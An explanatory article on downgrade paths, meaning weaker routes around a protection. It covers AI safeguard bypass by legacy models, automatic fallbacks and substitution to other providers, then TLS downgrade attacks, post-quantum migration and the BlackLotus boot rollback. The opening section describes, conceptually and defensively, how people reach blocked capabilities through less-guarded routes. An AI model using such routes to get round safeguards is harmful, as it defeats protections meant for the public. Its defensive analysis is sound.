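# Downgrade paths and legacy fallbacks in AI safeguards

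## What a downgrade path is

A downgrade path is a route to a protected capability where the protection is older, weaker or absent. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers have studied it since the 1990s. Two computers that supported strong encryption sometimes used weak encryption instead, because they still accepted an old method and an attacker could steer them towards it. AI developers now face versions of the same problem. A company may put strong safeguards around its newest model while an older model, a different kind of account or a rival's product offers much of the same help with fewer checks.

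### Basic terms

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs such as answers or predictions. Most current models learn from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *parameters* in its glossary as the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it processes an input. A chatbot combines a model with a user interface, content filters and other software. Many safeguards are in this surrounding software, so anyone who obtains the model alone gets it without those safeguards.

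Most people reach a model through an app or a website. Software developers often use an *API* (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. A company can use an API to build its own product on someone else's model, which stays on the provider's computers. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters, alter the model and run it on their own machines, where the provider sees none of the requests.

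A *safety classifier* is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers for dangerous content. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Testers often measure the strength of safeguards by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers.

### Three conditions

A weaker route is a downgrade path when three things are true:

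1. Two routes reach the same capability, or nearly the same.
2. The protection belongs to one of the routes and not to the capability itself.
3. Someone other than the defender can determine which route a request takes.

Some safeguards protect only one route to a thing. *CWE-420*, an entry in the public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers products that guard a main channel but give an alternate channel less protection. One of its examples is a chip with a protected register, a small storage cell that only approved components may change. The chip enforces this by checking the address of each request. But the register is mirrored at a second address that the check doesn't cover, so an unapproved component can change the register by writing there. The repair is to add the second address to the check. Encryption protects a file on every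 route, because a reader needs the key wherever the copy came from, so an attacker gains nothing by finding another encrypted copy.

The condition about who determines the route excludes many weak systems. For example, a developer may keep a version of a model without safeguards on an isolated machine for research, where no outsider can send it a request. Indirect control is enough to meet the condition. A user who can't choose a mode from a menu may still be able to create the circumstances that make the system switch modes.

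### Four kinds

A downgrade path takes a request somewhere other than the guarded model, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak the person stays with that model and looks for wording that gets past its guards. A request can end up on a downgrade path in four ways.

In a *forced downgrade*, an attacker makes a system use a weaker mode than it would otherwise have used. A burglar forces a downgrade by cutting the power to a card reader so that the guard has to open the door with an ordinary key. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) compares fifteen published attacks involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Typically, an attacker on the network tampers with the opening messages so that the two parties settle on a weaker mode than the one they prefer and support, and then defeats that weaker mode.

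*Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) defines downgrade resilience using a game. Two honest parties each have a list of the encryption options they support, and an attacker can read, drop or rewrite every message between them. The attacker wins if either party completes the connection with an option weaker than the strongest one on both lists. A protocol is downgrade-resilient if every efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of winning. In the paper's example, both parties prefer a new method designed to withstand quantum computers, but also list an old one so they can connect to older equipment. The attacker deletes the new method from both lists. This attack worked every time when the resulting key did not depend on the lists' original contents.

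That definition assumes that both parties are honest and want the strongest option, which is often untrue for AI safeguards. A filter against weapons advice protects the public from the user, who is one of the two parties to the connection. A user who wants the advice has no reason to detect a downgrade and may seek one out. Techniques that let two honest parties notice tampering therefore only partly apply.

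In an *automatic fallback*, the system switches by itself to another mode or model when some condition holds, such as a usage limit or a safety flag. For example, a shop's card terminal may accept a signature when it loses its connection. Automatic switching is common in AI products. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a set of models behind a router that moves to deeper reasoning when a request needs it. Unlike a jailbreak, a fallback needs no attacker, so someone making an ordinary request can end up on the weaker route by accident.

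When a system cannot complete a check, it can *fail open*, which means continuing without the protection, or *fail closed*, which means stopping. Alashwali and Rasmussen note that a high percentage of the mail servers that can encrypt messages fail open and send plain text when encryption cannot start. If a system fails open, an attacker who can make the check fail can also force a downgrade, so one mechanism can belong to both kinds of downgrade path.

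A *legacy version* is an older version that still works but no longer receives updates. Here the user chooses the older version, much as a bank customer can avoid the app's fingerprint check by using the telephone line, which still accepts a mother's maiden name. The user doesn't need to trick the system to select it, which separates this case from a jailbreak. MITRE's *CWE-757*, its catalogue entry on algorithm downgrade, mostly concerns systems that negotiate a method and fail to select the strongest one both sides support. But one of its observed examples is an attacker who selects an older version of a program to exploit its flaws, and MITRE adds that not every downgrade attack requires interfering with the network.

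An automatic fallback and a user's choice can differ mainly in whether the company's software or the user sends the request to a less capable model. On a help page for its Claude models, Anthropic explains that users can turn off automatic switching. A request that would have fallen back then pauses the conversation, and the user can send the same message to a less capable model by hand.

*Substitution* means going to a different provider, model or product that lacks the safeguard, without attacking the protected system. A teenager who is refused cigarettes at one shop tries the shop next door. A jailbreak leaves traces with the provider under attack, but a substitution leaves that provider with at most a record of a refusal, and often nothing. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives some evidence that safeguards vary greatly by company and subject.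 FAR.AI used a random search to estimate what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for each model and subject area. Some safeguards held up well, while others failed quickly and cheaply, so FAR.AI warns that people stopped by one model could shop around for another.

FAR.AI's measurements also show how downgrades and jailbreaks combine. The weaker route usually has some safeguards left, so a person who takes it may still need a jailbreak, but an easier one. Fixing a jailbreak on the newest model does not make other routes harder to jailbreak.

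### Why weaker routes stay open

Compatibility is the oldest reason for keeping a downgrade path. Alashwali and Rasmussen name it as the main reason protocol developers keep supporting weak versions and algorithms, since switching them off would cut off people whose equipment doesn't support anything newer. Companies that build products on an AI model are in a similar position, because a replacement model may answer differently and break software that worked with the old one.

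Downgrade paths can also cut costs, because a request takes less computing power when it goes to a smaller model or passes through fewer checks. Customers also want some answer rather than none. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months until the classifiers were more precise.

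Privacy can require a route with less monitoring. Under *zero data retention*, a provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to insist on this, but the provider then has no stored records to search for misuse that shows up only across many requests. *Grandfathering*, which has more to do with law and fairness, exempts what already exists from a new rule, temporarily or permanently, because lawmakers and companies hesitate to penalise people for a product that broke no rule when they bought it.

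Some weaker routes have value. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, credits open-weight models with distributing power, reducing single points of failure and making safety research easier. Other weak routes have no reason behind them. MITRE classes the unprotected alternate channel as an omission, meaning that the designers left out a precaution, and its first advice is to identify every alternate channel. In one of its examples, a product locked users out after too many wrong passwords on its normal screen, but anyone guessing through the API could avoid the lockout.

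### An example with three routes

Suppose a provider offers one capability by three routes. The figures are invented.

| Route | Share of ordinary traffic | Attack success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version, full safeguards | 90% | 1% | 0.90 points |
| Older version, some safeguards | 9% | 5% | 0.45 points |
| Old interface, few safeguards | 1% | 60% | 0.60 points |
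| All traffic | 100% | | 1.95% |

The average attack success rate, weighted by each route's share of traffic, is 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.95%. A provider could honestly publish this average, which is the right figure if harmful requests are distributed across the routes as ordinary requests are. An attacker who can choose the route has no reason to follow that distribution, so the relevant figure for that attacker is the highest rate on any route, 60%.

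Some real attackers probably know about the old interface, but many probably don't. If one attacker in ten knows and the rest use the old and new interfaces in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1.95%, or about 7.8%. That is four times the published average, and it rises as more attackers learn about the old interface.

Relying on the average can also lead a provider to choose the wrong improvement. Suppose the provider can afford only one. Cutting the newest version's attack success rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the average to 1.14%, while closing the old interface and moving its users to the newest version would lower it only to 1.36%. The first option looks better by the average, but an attacker who can choose where to attack would still have a 60% chance of success. Closing the old interface would cut that attacker's best chance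 to 5%.

Repeated attempts widen the gap. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, someone on the 1% route needs 92 attempts for a 60% chance of at least one success, while someone on the old interface needs only one. The provider is also much more likely to notice 92 harmful requests from one account than a single request, particularly on the route it watches most closely.

### How much capability is left

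All of this assumes that the three routes give access to the same capability. A route with weaker safeguards matters only if it still offers enough capability to do harm, and an old or small model may readily answer a dangerous question but get it wrong.

Suppose that, in the example, the two better-guarded routes run models that give useful help 80% of the time when they answer a harmful request, while the old interface runs a model that does so only 2% of the time. The chance of getting useful help is 0.8% on the newest version, 4% on the older version and 1.2% on the old interface. The attacker's best choice is now the older version, even though the old interface refuses far less. If the model behind the old interface improved until it gave useful help about 7% of the time, the old interface would be the best choice again.

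Anthropic relies on this kind of reasoning for its biology fallback. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else, while Opus 5 is less capable in biology and cannot help such a user as much. If that is right, sending a flagged request to Opus 5 reduces the danger, regardless of which model has stronger safeguards. The argument has to be made separately for each subject, because a model too weak to help with a pathogen may still be able to write a convincing fraudulent email.

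This judgment also has to be made again as other models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *marginal risk* as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For substitution, the same comparison measures how much risk a refusal prevents, which is little if an equally capable model elsewhere will answer. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and their users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. A model that is too weak to be a useful substitute when a safeguard is deployed may therefore become one within a year.

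## How web encryption was forced into weaker modes

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts traffic between a client, usually a web browser, and a server, and lets the client check that it has reached the right server. Netscape created the earliest versions in the mid-1990s under the name SSL. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, then took over the protocol and released TLS 1.0 in 1999. The designers added a check against downgrades in 1996, but attackers still had some way to force a connection into a weaker mode in every version up to TLS 1.2.

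### How the handshake works

Each connection starts with a *handshake*, in which client and server agree on a version and a set of algorithms and create shared keys. In TLS 1.2, using the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key, it goes like this:

1. The client sends a hello message with the newest version it supports, a random number, and a list of *cipher suites* (named combinations of algorithms) in order of preference.
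2. The server picks a version and a cipher suite. It sends these back with its own random number and a certificate, which ties a public key to the server's name.
3. The server sends the numbers that the client needs for the key exchange, and signs them together with the two random numbers. The client replies with a number of its own.
4. Each side calculates the same secret from these numbers and derives encryption keys from it.
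5. Each side sends a Finished message. This contains a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag calculated from the secret and from the handshake messages as that side saw them. If a tag is wrong, the connection ends.

TLS 1.2 also allows an older method based on RSA encryption. The client generates the secret, encrypts it with the public key in the server's certificate and sends it to the server.

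The hello messages travel unprotected because the two sides have no shared key yet. Someone who controls part of the network between them, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, can therefore rewrite the client's list to contain only weak cipher suites, and the server will pick one of those. The Finished messages should expose the change, since the client's tag covers the original list and the server's tag covers the altered one.

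The tags depend on the secret, which is only as strong as the options the attacker has just tampered with. An attacker who can work out the secret before the handshake ends can calculate valid tags for both sides, so neither notices the tampering. Several of the attacks below rely on this circularity. The others avoid the check or use a version of the protocol that lacks it.

### Rollbacks in SSL 2.0 and 3.0

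SSL 2.0 did not check whether the list of cipher suites had been altered in transit. Wagner and Schneier (1997) explained in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* that an attacker could edit this list and silently push an American user onto deliberately weakened export encryption, even when the browser and server both preferred something stronger. Against an attacker who could change messages, SSL 2.0 was only as strong as the weakest option both sides accepted. Alashwali and Rasmussen point out that this could even be a "NULL" cipher suite, which doesn't encrypt.

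SSL 3.0 introduced the Finished tags in 1996, which closed this hole for connections that used the new version. But many servers still supported SSL 2.0. An attacker could change the version number in the client's hello from 3.0 to 2.0, and these servers would fall back to the old version. The handshake then followed the rules of SSL 2.0, which had no tags to reveal the change.

SSL 3.0 had another gap, which remained through TLS 1.2. The server's signature in step 3 doesn't cover the name of the chosen cipher suite. In principle, an attacker could make the server use one key-exchange method while the client expected another. The client would then misread the server's numbers and produce a breakable key. Alashwali and Rasmussen class the original SSL 3.0 attack as theoretical, but a close variant published in 2012 had a working implementation, and the same gap allowed Logjam in 2015.

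### POODLE

In the 2000s and early 2010s, some web servers mishandled version numbers and rejected connections from newer browsers instead of replying with the newest version of the encryption protocol they supported. Browser makers worked around this by having the browser retry with an older version whenever a handshake failed, which engineers called the "downgrade dance".

In 2014, the Google researchers Möller, Duong and Kotowicz showed in *This POODLE Bites* how to turn the workaround into an attack. The browser can't tell a faulty server from an attacker who blocks its messages, so an attacker could block the first connection attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. A flaw in how that version pads messages to a fixed block length then let the attacker recover small parts of the encrypted traffic, including the cookies that keep a user logged in. According to Google's announcement,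 *This POODLE bites* (2014), SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old by then and nearly all browsers still supported it.

The Finished check works properly throughout the POODLE attack. Each retry is a new handshake in which the browser itself offers SSL 3.0, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any messages, and both sides' tags match. The record of each handshake is correct but doesn't include the earlier failed attempts. POODLE forces a downgrade through the browser's automatic fallback and doesn't need a weakness in how the two sides negotiate within a single handshake.

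### Export-grade keys

In the 1990s, US law restricted the export of strong encryption. To sell their software abroad, American companies added *export-grade* cipher suites, which limited public keys to 512 bits and the keys that encrypt the data to 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for computers to try them all. A server with customers in several countries had to support both strong and export-grade encryption, because a browser sold abroad might support only the weaker one.

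Support for export-grade cipher suites outlasted the US export rules that led to them. The industry deprecated the suites in 2000. When Freier and two co-authors republished the SSL 3.0 specification as an RFC in 2011, they kept its discussion of the export rules but added that the rules no longer applied. Yet about 25% of web servers still supported export-grade suites in early 2016, according to *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016).

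Compatibility partly explains why servers kept the old suites enabled. Probably just as important, the suites looked harmless. An up-to-date browser did not ask for them, and a server would choose one only if the client offered nothing stronger, so an administrator who left them on saw no effect on modern users. That reasoning depended on nobody being able to alter the client's offer, and two attacks in 2015 showed that it was wrong for TLS. Bhargavan's *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* dates the attacks to March and May.

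*FREAK* attacked RSA key exchange. The attacker changed the client's list of ciphers to request export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a temporary 512-bit key. A client that had asked for ordinary RSA should have rejected this reply, because ordinary RSA key exchange has no such message. Some clients had a bug that made them accept it and encrypt the secret with the weak key. The attacker could then break the key, read the secret and forge the Finished tags.

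*Logjam* did the same to Diffie-Hellman without needing such a bug. The attacker again altered the list so that the server chose an export-grade suite, then changed the server's answer so that the client saw an ordinary one. The server's signature was genuine but, as in the SSL 3.0 attack, did not cover the suite's name. The client received a correctly signed set of small numbers, and many clients accepted numbers of any size. The attacker could compute the secret from them before the Finished messages were due. So a browser that offered only strong suites could still end up with a 512-bit key because the server supported a weak one.

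Another attack, *SLOTH*, published in January 2016, exploited weak hash functions in the same check. The Finished tag is computed from a *hash* of the handshake messages, a short fingerprint of fixed length. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 required the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which an attacker may be able to find two different inputs with the same hash. If the altered and original messages have the same hash, the tags match even though the two sides saw different messages, and the attacker doesn't need to know the secret.

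### DROWN and the stripping of mail encryption

FREAK and Logjam required at least one of the two parties to the connection to support weak cryptography. *DROWN*, from 2016, could also exploit a third machine, because many organisations use one certificate, and so one RSA key, on several servers. In the variant that Alashwali and Rasmussen examine, the attacker alters the hello messages so that a modern client and server use RSA for the key exchange. The attacker also sends specially prepared messages to another server that has the same RSA key and still runs SSL 2.0. That server's responses leak enough information to decrypt the secret from the modern connection, and the attacker can then forge the Finished tags as before.

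A strong 2,048-bit key does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never has to break the key. Switching off an old mode such as SSL 2.0 protects a key only once it is off on every machine that holds the key. If an administrator switches it off on the main web server but forgets a mail server with the same certificate, the web server is still vulnerable.

Email had a simpler problem, because connections between mail servers start in plain text. The receiving server announces that it supports STARTTLS, the command for switching to TLS, and the sender then asks to switch. If an attacker deletes or garbles the announcement, the server appears unable to encrypt. Most senders then fail open and send the message unencrypted, so no TLS handshake begins and there is no Finished check to catch the change.

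Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a 2015 internet survey that found corrupted STARTTLS commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. The survey shows that stripping was common, but it doesn't establish how often anyone read the mail as a result. Failing closed would have solved the problem, but few operators would accept it because a sender that insisted on encryption could not deliver to servers that really didn't support it.

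Some downgrades came from products that organisations had installed on purpose. Many companies and antivirus programs route encrypted web traffic through a *proxy*, which decrypts it, inspects it and opens a second encrypted connection to the website. The browser's settings don't affect that second connection. In measurements from 2017, 10% to 40% of the proxied connections offered algorithms already known to be broken.

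### What the attacks have in common

Alashwali and Rasmussen sort fifteen attacks by four properties. The *element* is what the attacker changes: the algorithm, the protocol version, or the whole TLS layer, as when mail is sent in plain text. The *vulnerability* may be in an implementation, the protocol's design, or the trust model, which is the wider arrangement of keys and trusted parties. The *method* is modifying, dropping or injecting messages. The *damage* is either broken security, where the attacker defeats a guarantee such as secrecy, or weakened security, where the parties use a less preferred mode that nobody has broken yet.

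| Attack | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 cipher suite rollback | Algorithm | Design | Modification | Broken |
| SSL 3.0 version rollback | Version | Design | Modification | Broken |
| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation | Modification | Broken |
| Logjam | Algorithm | Design | Modification | Broken |
| DROWN | Algorithm | Trust model | Modification | Broken |
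| Mail encryption stripping | Layer | Design | Modification | Broken |
| Forward secrecy rollback | Algorithm | Implementation | Dropping | Weakened |
| Retry attack on a TLS 1.3 draft | Algorithm | Design | Injection | Weakened |

In the forward secrecy rollback, the attacker removes a message so that the two sides use a key exchange without *forward secrecy*, which protects past conversations even if a long-term key is stolen. The attacker learns nothing at the time, but can read the recorded traffic if the server's key later leaks. Of the fifteen attacks, only this one and the retry attack merely weaken security.

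The vulnerability column is the most useful in practice because it shows who can fix each flaw. A software maker could fix FREAK with an update. Fixing Logjam completely required a protocol change, but browsers could protect their users sooner by rejecting small keys. Only the people who manage an organisation's certificates could deal with DROWN. The classification is less firm than it looks in the table, because six of the fifteen attacks had working implementations and the other nine were theoretical or inferred from measurements. Alashwali and Rasmussen classified those nine partly by assuming the worst case.

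Bhargavan and colleagues defined what a protocol must guarantee to prevent all such attacks. In their model, each party starts with a fixed configuration, which covers the versions, algorithms and keys it accepts and its order of preference. For any two configurations, a function called *Nego* gives the mode the parties would reach without interference. A protocol is *downgrade secure* if an attacker who controls the network cannot get either party to complete the handshake in any other mode. The guarantee applies only to pairs of configurations for which the designers promise protection.

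The attacker succeeds by changing which option the parties choose, however strong or weak that option is. If the parties use a weak algorithm because an administrator put it at the top of the list, that is a bad configuration but not a downgrade. Gupta and Rana, whose definition appeared earlier, compare the result with the strongest option on both lists. The two definitions agree only when both parties rank their options by strength.

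Bhargavan and colleagues prove that in a downgrade-secure protocol, supporting a weak mode does not harm two parties who would never choose it without an attacker's interference. Administrators who left export-grade suites at the bottom of the list were in effect assuming that TLS had this property. TLS 1.0 to 1.2 lacked it, because a client had no protection from a downgrade when the server supported weak Diffie-Hellman numbers. SSH, which programmers use to log in to remote machines, has the property when both sides prove their identity with strong keys, because each side signs all the messages that determine the mode.

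The definition covers cases where one careful party can protect the other. But if both accept an entirely insecure mode, an attacker can impersonate either of them in it, and Bhargavan and colleagues conclude that cryptography offers no sound way to stop the downgrade.

### Defences and their limits

#### Signing the whole negotiation

In TLS 1.3 the server signs the entire handshake so far, including both hello messages, with the long-term key in its certificate. An attacker who alters the client's list now has to forge this signature, and weakening the key exchange doesn't help with that. The Finished tags remain as a further check. TLS 1.3 also removes many of the weak options, including RSA key exchange and Diffie-Hellman numbers chosen by the server.

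TLS 1.3's downgrade protection covers only connections that use TLS 1.3. When Bhargavan and colleagues analysed the tenth draft of the standard, they found that an attacker could change the offered version to TLS 1.2, or block messages until the client retried with TLS 1.2, and then use the older attacks on that version. In a third attack, the attacker injected a message asking the client to retry with different key-exchange parameters. The draft restarted its record of the handshake after such a message, so the final signature did not cover the earlier messages. The eleventh draft continued the record across retries, which ended the third attack, and added a defence against version changes.

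#### The fallback signal

Möller and colleagues recommended that browsers switch off SSL 3.0 or, if they could not, add a signal to their retries. The IETF standardised the signal in 2015 as RFC 7507. A client that retries with an older version adds a special value to its list of cipher suites to show that it supports a newer one. If the server also supports a newer version, it ends the connection, because the first attempt should have succeeded.

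The client and server must both implement the signal, and the servers that first made retries necessary were badly maintained. The signal is also sent in the client's hello message, where an attacker can delete it. The Finished tags will reveal the deletion unless the attacker can forge them, as Logjam allowed. Bhargavan and colleagues therefore did not consider the signal sufficient for clients that might fall back from TLS 1.3 to TLS 1.2.

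#### A warning in the server's random number

Their own proposal, designed with the IETF's TLS working group, puts the warning in a part of the server's reply that the older protocol already protects. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but receives a request for an older version marks the random number in its reply. In the current standard, Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the last eight of the number's 32 bytes spell "DOWNGRD" followed by a code for the version. If a TLS 1.3 client finds this mark, both sides support TLS 1.3 and somebody must have interfered, so the client ends the connection.

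The method works with TLS 1.2 because the server has always signed both random numbers in step 3 of the handshake, so an attacker can't erase the mark without invalidating the signature. Older clients treat the eight bytes as random, so servers could adopt the mark and still connect to them.

With RSA key exchange, the server doesn't send that signed message, and Rescorla notes that the mark then gives no protection. The mark also works only if software implements it correctly. A test report in Mozilla's bug tracker describes a server that passed three checks but failed to send the mark to clients limited to TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Developers have since closed the report, but this kind of error can go unnoticed for a long time because a missing mark causes no visible fault.

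#### Rules that browsers remember

None of these mechanisms helps if TLS never starts. When a person types a web address, the browser may first send an unencrypted request. An attacker can answer it and keep the whole visit unencrypted, much as with mail. *HTTP Strict Transport Security* (HSTS), which the IETF standardised in 2012, lets a website require browsers to connect to it only over encryption for a set time, commonly a year. Once the browser has stored the rule, it refuses unencrypted connections to that site until the rule expires.

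The browser has to learn a site's HSTS rule over a connection that nobody has tampered with, so an attacker who is present on the first visit can suppress it. Engineers call this weakness *trust on first use*. HSTS also controls only whether the browser encrypts, not the minimum TLS version or key size, so on its own it would have done nothing against Logjam.

#### Removing old versions

A protocol with only one mode has nothing to downgrade to. Removal is therefore the most reliable defence, and it doesn't depend on finding every flaw in the negotiation. It is also the one that breaks old equipment. The IETF has banned one old version after another, but only long after publishing a replacement:

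| Version | Replacement available | IETF ban | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1996 (SSL 3.0) | 2011 (RFC 6176) | 15 years |
| SSL 3.0 | 1999 (TLS 1.0) | 2015 (RFC 7568) | 16 years |
| TLS 1.0 | 2006 (TLS 1.1) | 2021 (RFC 8996) | 15 years |
| TLS 1.1 | 2008 (TLS 1.2) | 2021 (RFC 8996) | 13 years |

A public attack can speed up a ban. The ban on SSL 3.0 came only eight months after the POODLE attack, although the protocol had had a successor for more than fifteen years. Even after a ban, each operator still has to disable the protocol. Bhargavan and colleagues report that 10% of web servers supported SSL 2.0 in early 2016, five years after the IETF had prohibited it and some twenty years after SSL 3.0 had fixed its best-known flaw.

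TLS 1.2 is now starting to be phased out, as its predecessors were. *RFC 9846*, published in July 2026, replaces the TLS 1.2 specification and forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1. TLS 1.2 remains in use, and Bortzmeyer (2026) explains in *RFC 9851 : TLS 1.2 is in Feature Freeze* that this is still allowed, but that the IETF will add no new features. TLS 1.3 came out in 2018, so if TLS 1.2 lasts as long after its replacement as its predecessors did, a ban would come between 2031 and 2034.

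### The move to post-quantum encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and Diffie-Hellman. Developers are therefore adding *post-quantum* methods, which should resist such a machine. For now, they often combine one with a classical method in a *hybrid*, so that an attacker has to break both. During the changeover, most systems must also accept purely classical connections, so today's standard encryption becomes the weak option they still allow, as the export-grade suites once were.

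An attacker who forces two parties onto a classical key exchange today can record their traffic and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available, perhaps years later. Gupta and Rana compare deleting the post-quantum option with Logjam, but note that a hybrid method within TLS 1.3 is protected by the signed handshake. To remove the option, an attacker would have to forge a signature during the connection, and a quantum computer built later can't change a completed handshake. The lessons of 2015 have therefore largely carried over to key exchange on the web.

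*Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026) proposes a scheme for Wi-Fi networks without passwords in which the access point announces that it supports a hybrid method of key establishment. Older devices ignore the announcement and connect classically. An attacker can strip the announcement so that a new device also connects classically. To counter this, the scheme includes everything the access point offered in the key calculation, which exposes tampering afterwards, and lets the device remember networks that supported the hybrid method. Neither measure protects the first connection to an unfamiliar network, because Wi-Fi announcements are unprotected at that stage.

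Some developers openly accept the risk. *An ETSI GS QKD compliant TLS implementation* (2025) describes a version of TLS that takes its keys from quantum key distribution, which shares keys through quantum signals. This version can also connect to ordinary TLS software. Its developers write that an attacker could exploit this compatibility to force a classical connection, but they consider it a reasonable compromise while few people use the new protocol. Users who need strict protection can switch compatibility off.

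By contrast, *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a design for protecting small companies' cloud data that leaves nothing to negotiate. It has one post-quantum method of establishing keys and one cipher, so an attacker has no weaker mode to force a connection into. This is practical for a company that controls every client, but a public website can't do it without turning away visitors whose browsers lack the new method.

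Certificates are the harder problem for the web, because signing the whole handshake helps only while nobody can forge the signature. In *PQC Continuity*, Sheffer and Reddy (2026) expect many servers to hold both a classical and a post-quantum certificate for years. An attacker with a quantum computer, possibly a secret one, could work out the private key behind the classical certificate, hide the post-quantum one and impersonate the server with a signature that looks genuine. This is the same circularity as in Logjam, but in the certificate rather than the key exchange, because the check relies on the algorithm that the attacker has broken.

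Sheffer and Reddy's proposal, a draft that the IETF has not adopted as a standard, borrows from HSTS. The server sends a commitment to present a post-quantum certificate for a stated period, and the client stores it and rejects a purely classical certificate until the period ends. If the server stops presenting a post-quantum certificate before then, those clients can't connect, so Sheffer and Reddy advise operators to begin with periods of about a day. As with HSTS, an attacker who controls the first connection can prevent the client from receiving the commitment. In slides for an IETF meeting, Sheffer and Reddy called the proposal "a mitigation, not a complete fix", and said that most clients would have to accept both kinds of certificate for a long time.

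## Old signed software that devices still trust

Browsers and servers retire an old version of TLS by refusing to negotiate it, and phones and computers similarly need a way to refuse old programs. When a publisher fixes a flaw, it releases a new version, but devices may still accept copies of the flawed one. In a *rollback attack*, an attacker puts an old copy back on a device, which brings back its flaws. *Rollback protection* stops a device from accepting an older version of its software.

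### What a signature proves

*Code signing* lets a device check where a program came from:

1. The publisher calculates a hash of the program, which changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key.
3. The device calculates the hash again and uses the matching public key to check the signature.

A valid signature shows that the key holder approved exactly this file, but not whether the publisher has since found a flaw in it. The check gives the same result ten years later, so a genuine old release passes just as the current one does.

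*Secure boot* applies code signing while a device starts up. The software that runs first can control everything that loads after it, including antivirus programs, so each stage checks the next before starting it. On a Windows PC, the built-in firmware checks the *boot manager*, a small program that loads Windows. The firmware keeps a list of trusted certificates and files, called the DB, and a list of forbidden ones, called the DBX. Microsoft signed its older boot managers with one certificate from 2011, so firmware that trusts it accepts any of them that the DBX doesn't forbid.

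Old software is useful even to an attacker who has already broken into a device. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker who would lose control of a phone when the phone restarts. The attacker installs an older version of Android, restarts the phone, and uses a flaw in that version to install malware that survives restarts.

### BlackLotus

BlackLotus is a *bootkit*, malware that loads before the operating system. The security company ESET published the first analysis of it in March 2023. Sellers had offered it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022, and it worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers with Secure Boot switched on.

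In January 2022, Microsoft fixed the flaw that BlackLotus later exploited. The fix gave users a new boot manager, but the firmware still trusted the old ones. BlackLotus carried an old boot manager with a genuine Microsoft signature and replaced the new one with it. The US National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) reports that the flaw let the malware remove the Secure Boot policy. Without the policy, the old boot manager failed open. The malware then added its own key to those the computer trusted, so Secure Boot stayed on and accepted the malware.

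An attacker needed administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus, so it was mainly a way to hide on a computer and keep control of it. ESET found few samples and concluded that not many criminals were using it yet. The NSA said that BlackLotus could be stopped but that the patches had not ended the threat. It warned that the patches could create "a false sense of security" because they had replaced the flawed program without making devices reject the old version.

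### Why revocation has taken years

*Revocation* means withdrawing trust from something that a device used to accept. Microsoft has offered revocation for the old boot managers since 2023 but has repeatedly put off making it compulsory:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Microsoft fixes the flaw in new boot managers |
| May 2023 | Optional revocation, off by default, with enforcement planned for early 2024 |
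| April 2024 | Microsoft switches from listing individual boot managers to revoking the 2011 certificate |
| July 2024 | Microsoft adds a version counter and asks customers to start deploying the protections |
| June 2026 | Latest revision of the guide, still without an enforcement date |

Microsoft set out its original plan in *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) and the later steps in *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which it keeps revising. In the latter guide, Microsoft promises at least six months' notice before enforcement. If it has kept that promise, compulsory revocation had not begun by the start of December 2026, almost five years after the fix.

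The NSA found more vulnerable boot managers than the firmware's revocation list (DBX) could hold. It published hashes for eight of them but advised against relying on a list of hashes, since the malware's developers could quickly switch to another old file. Revoking the 2011 certificate takes one DBX entry and blocks every boot manager signed with it.

But the same entry blocks harmless uses of old boot managers. Recovery discs and USB drives stop working until their owners update them, so a person whose computer breaks down may be unable to start it from a recovery drive. Microsoft explains in its deployment advice that organisations that start computers over a network can't put the new boot manager on the server until every computer that uses the server trusts the new certificate, so one neglected machine can delay the update for the rest.

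Revocation also depends on firmware from many manufacturers, and Microsoft says it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware. Its list of known problems includes HP computers that need a firmware update before the revocation and some VMware virtual machines that fail to start after it. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the revocation, and the owner has to switch off Secure Boot to start an old boot manager again.

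These risks make the delay easier to defend. Leaving the old certificate trusted exposes people whose computers an attacker has already broken into, whereas a faulty revocation could disable computers that nobody has attacked. A home user may reasonably worry more than a government department about a computer that won't start, and less about a hidden intruder. The optional stage lets each choose, but users who never hear of it remain exposed.

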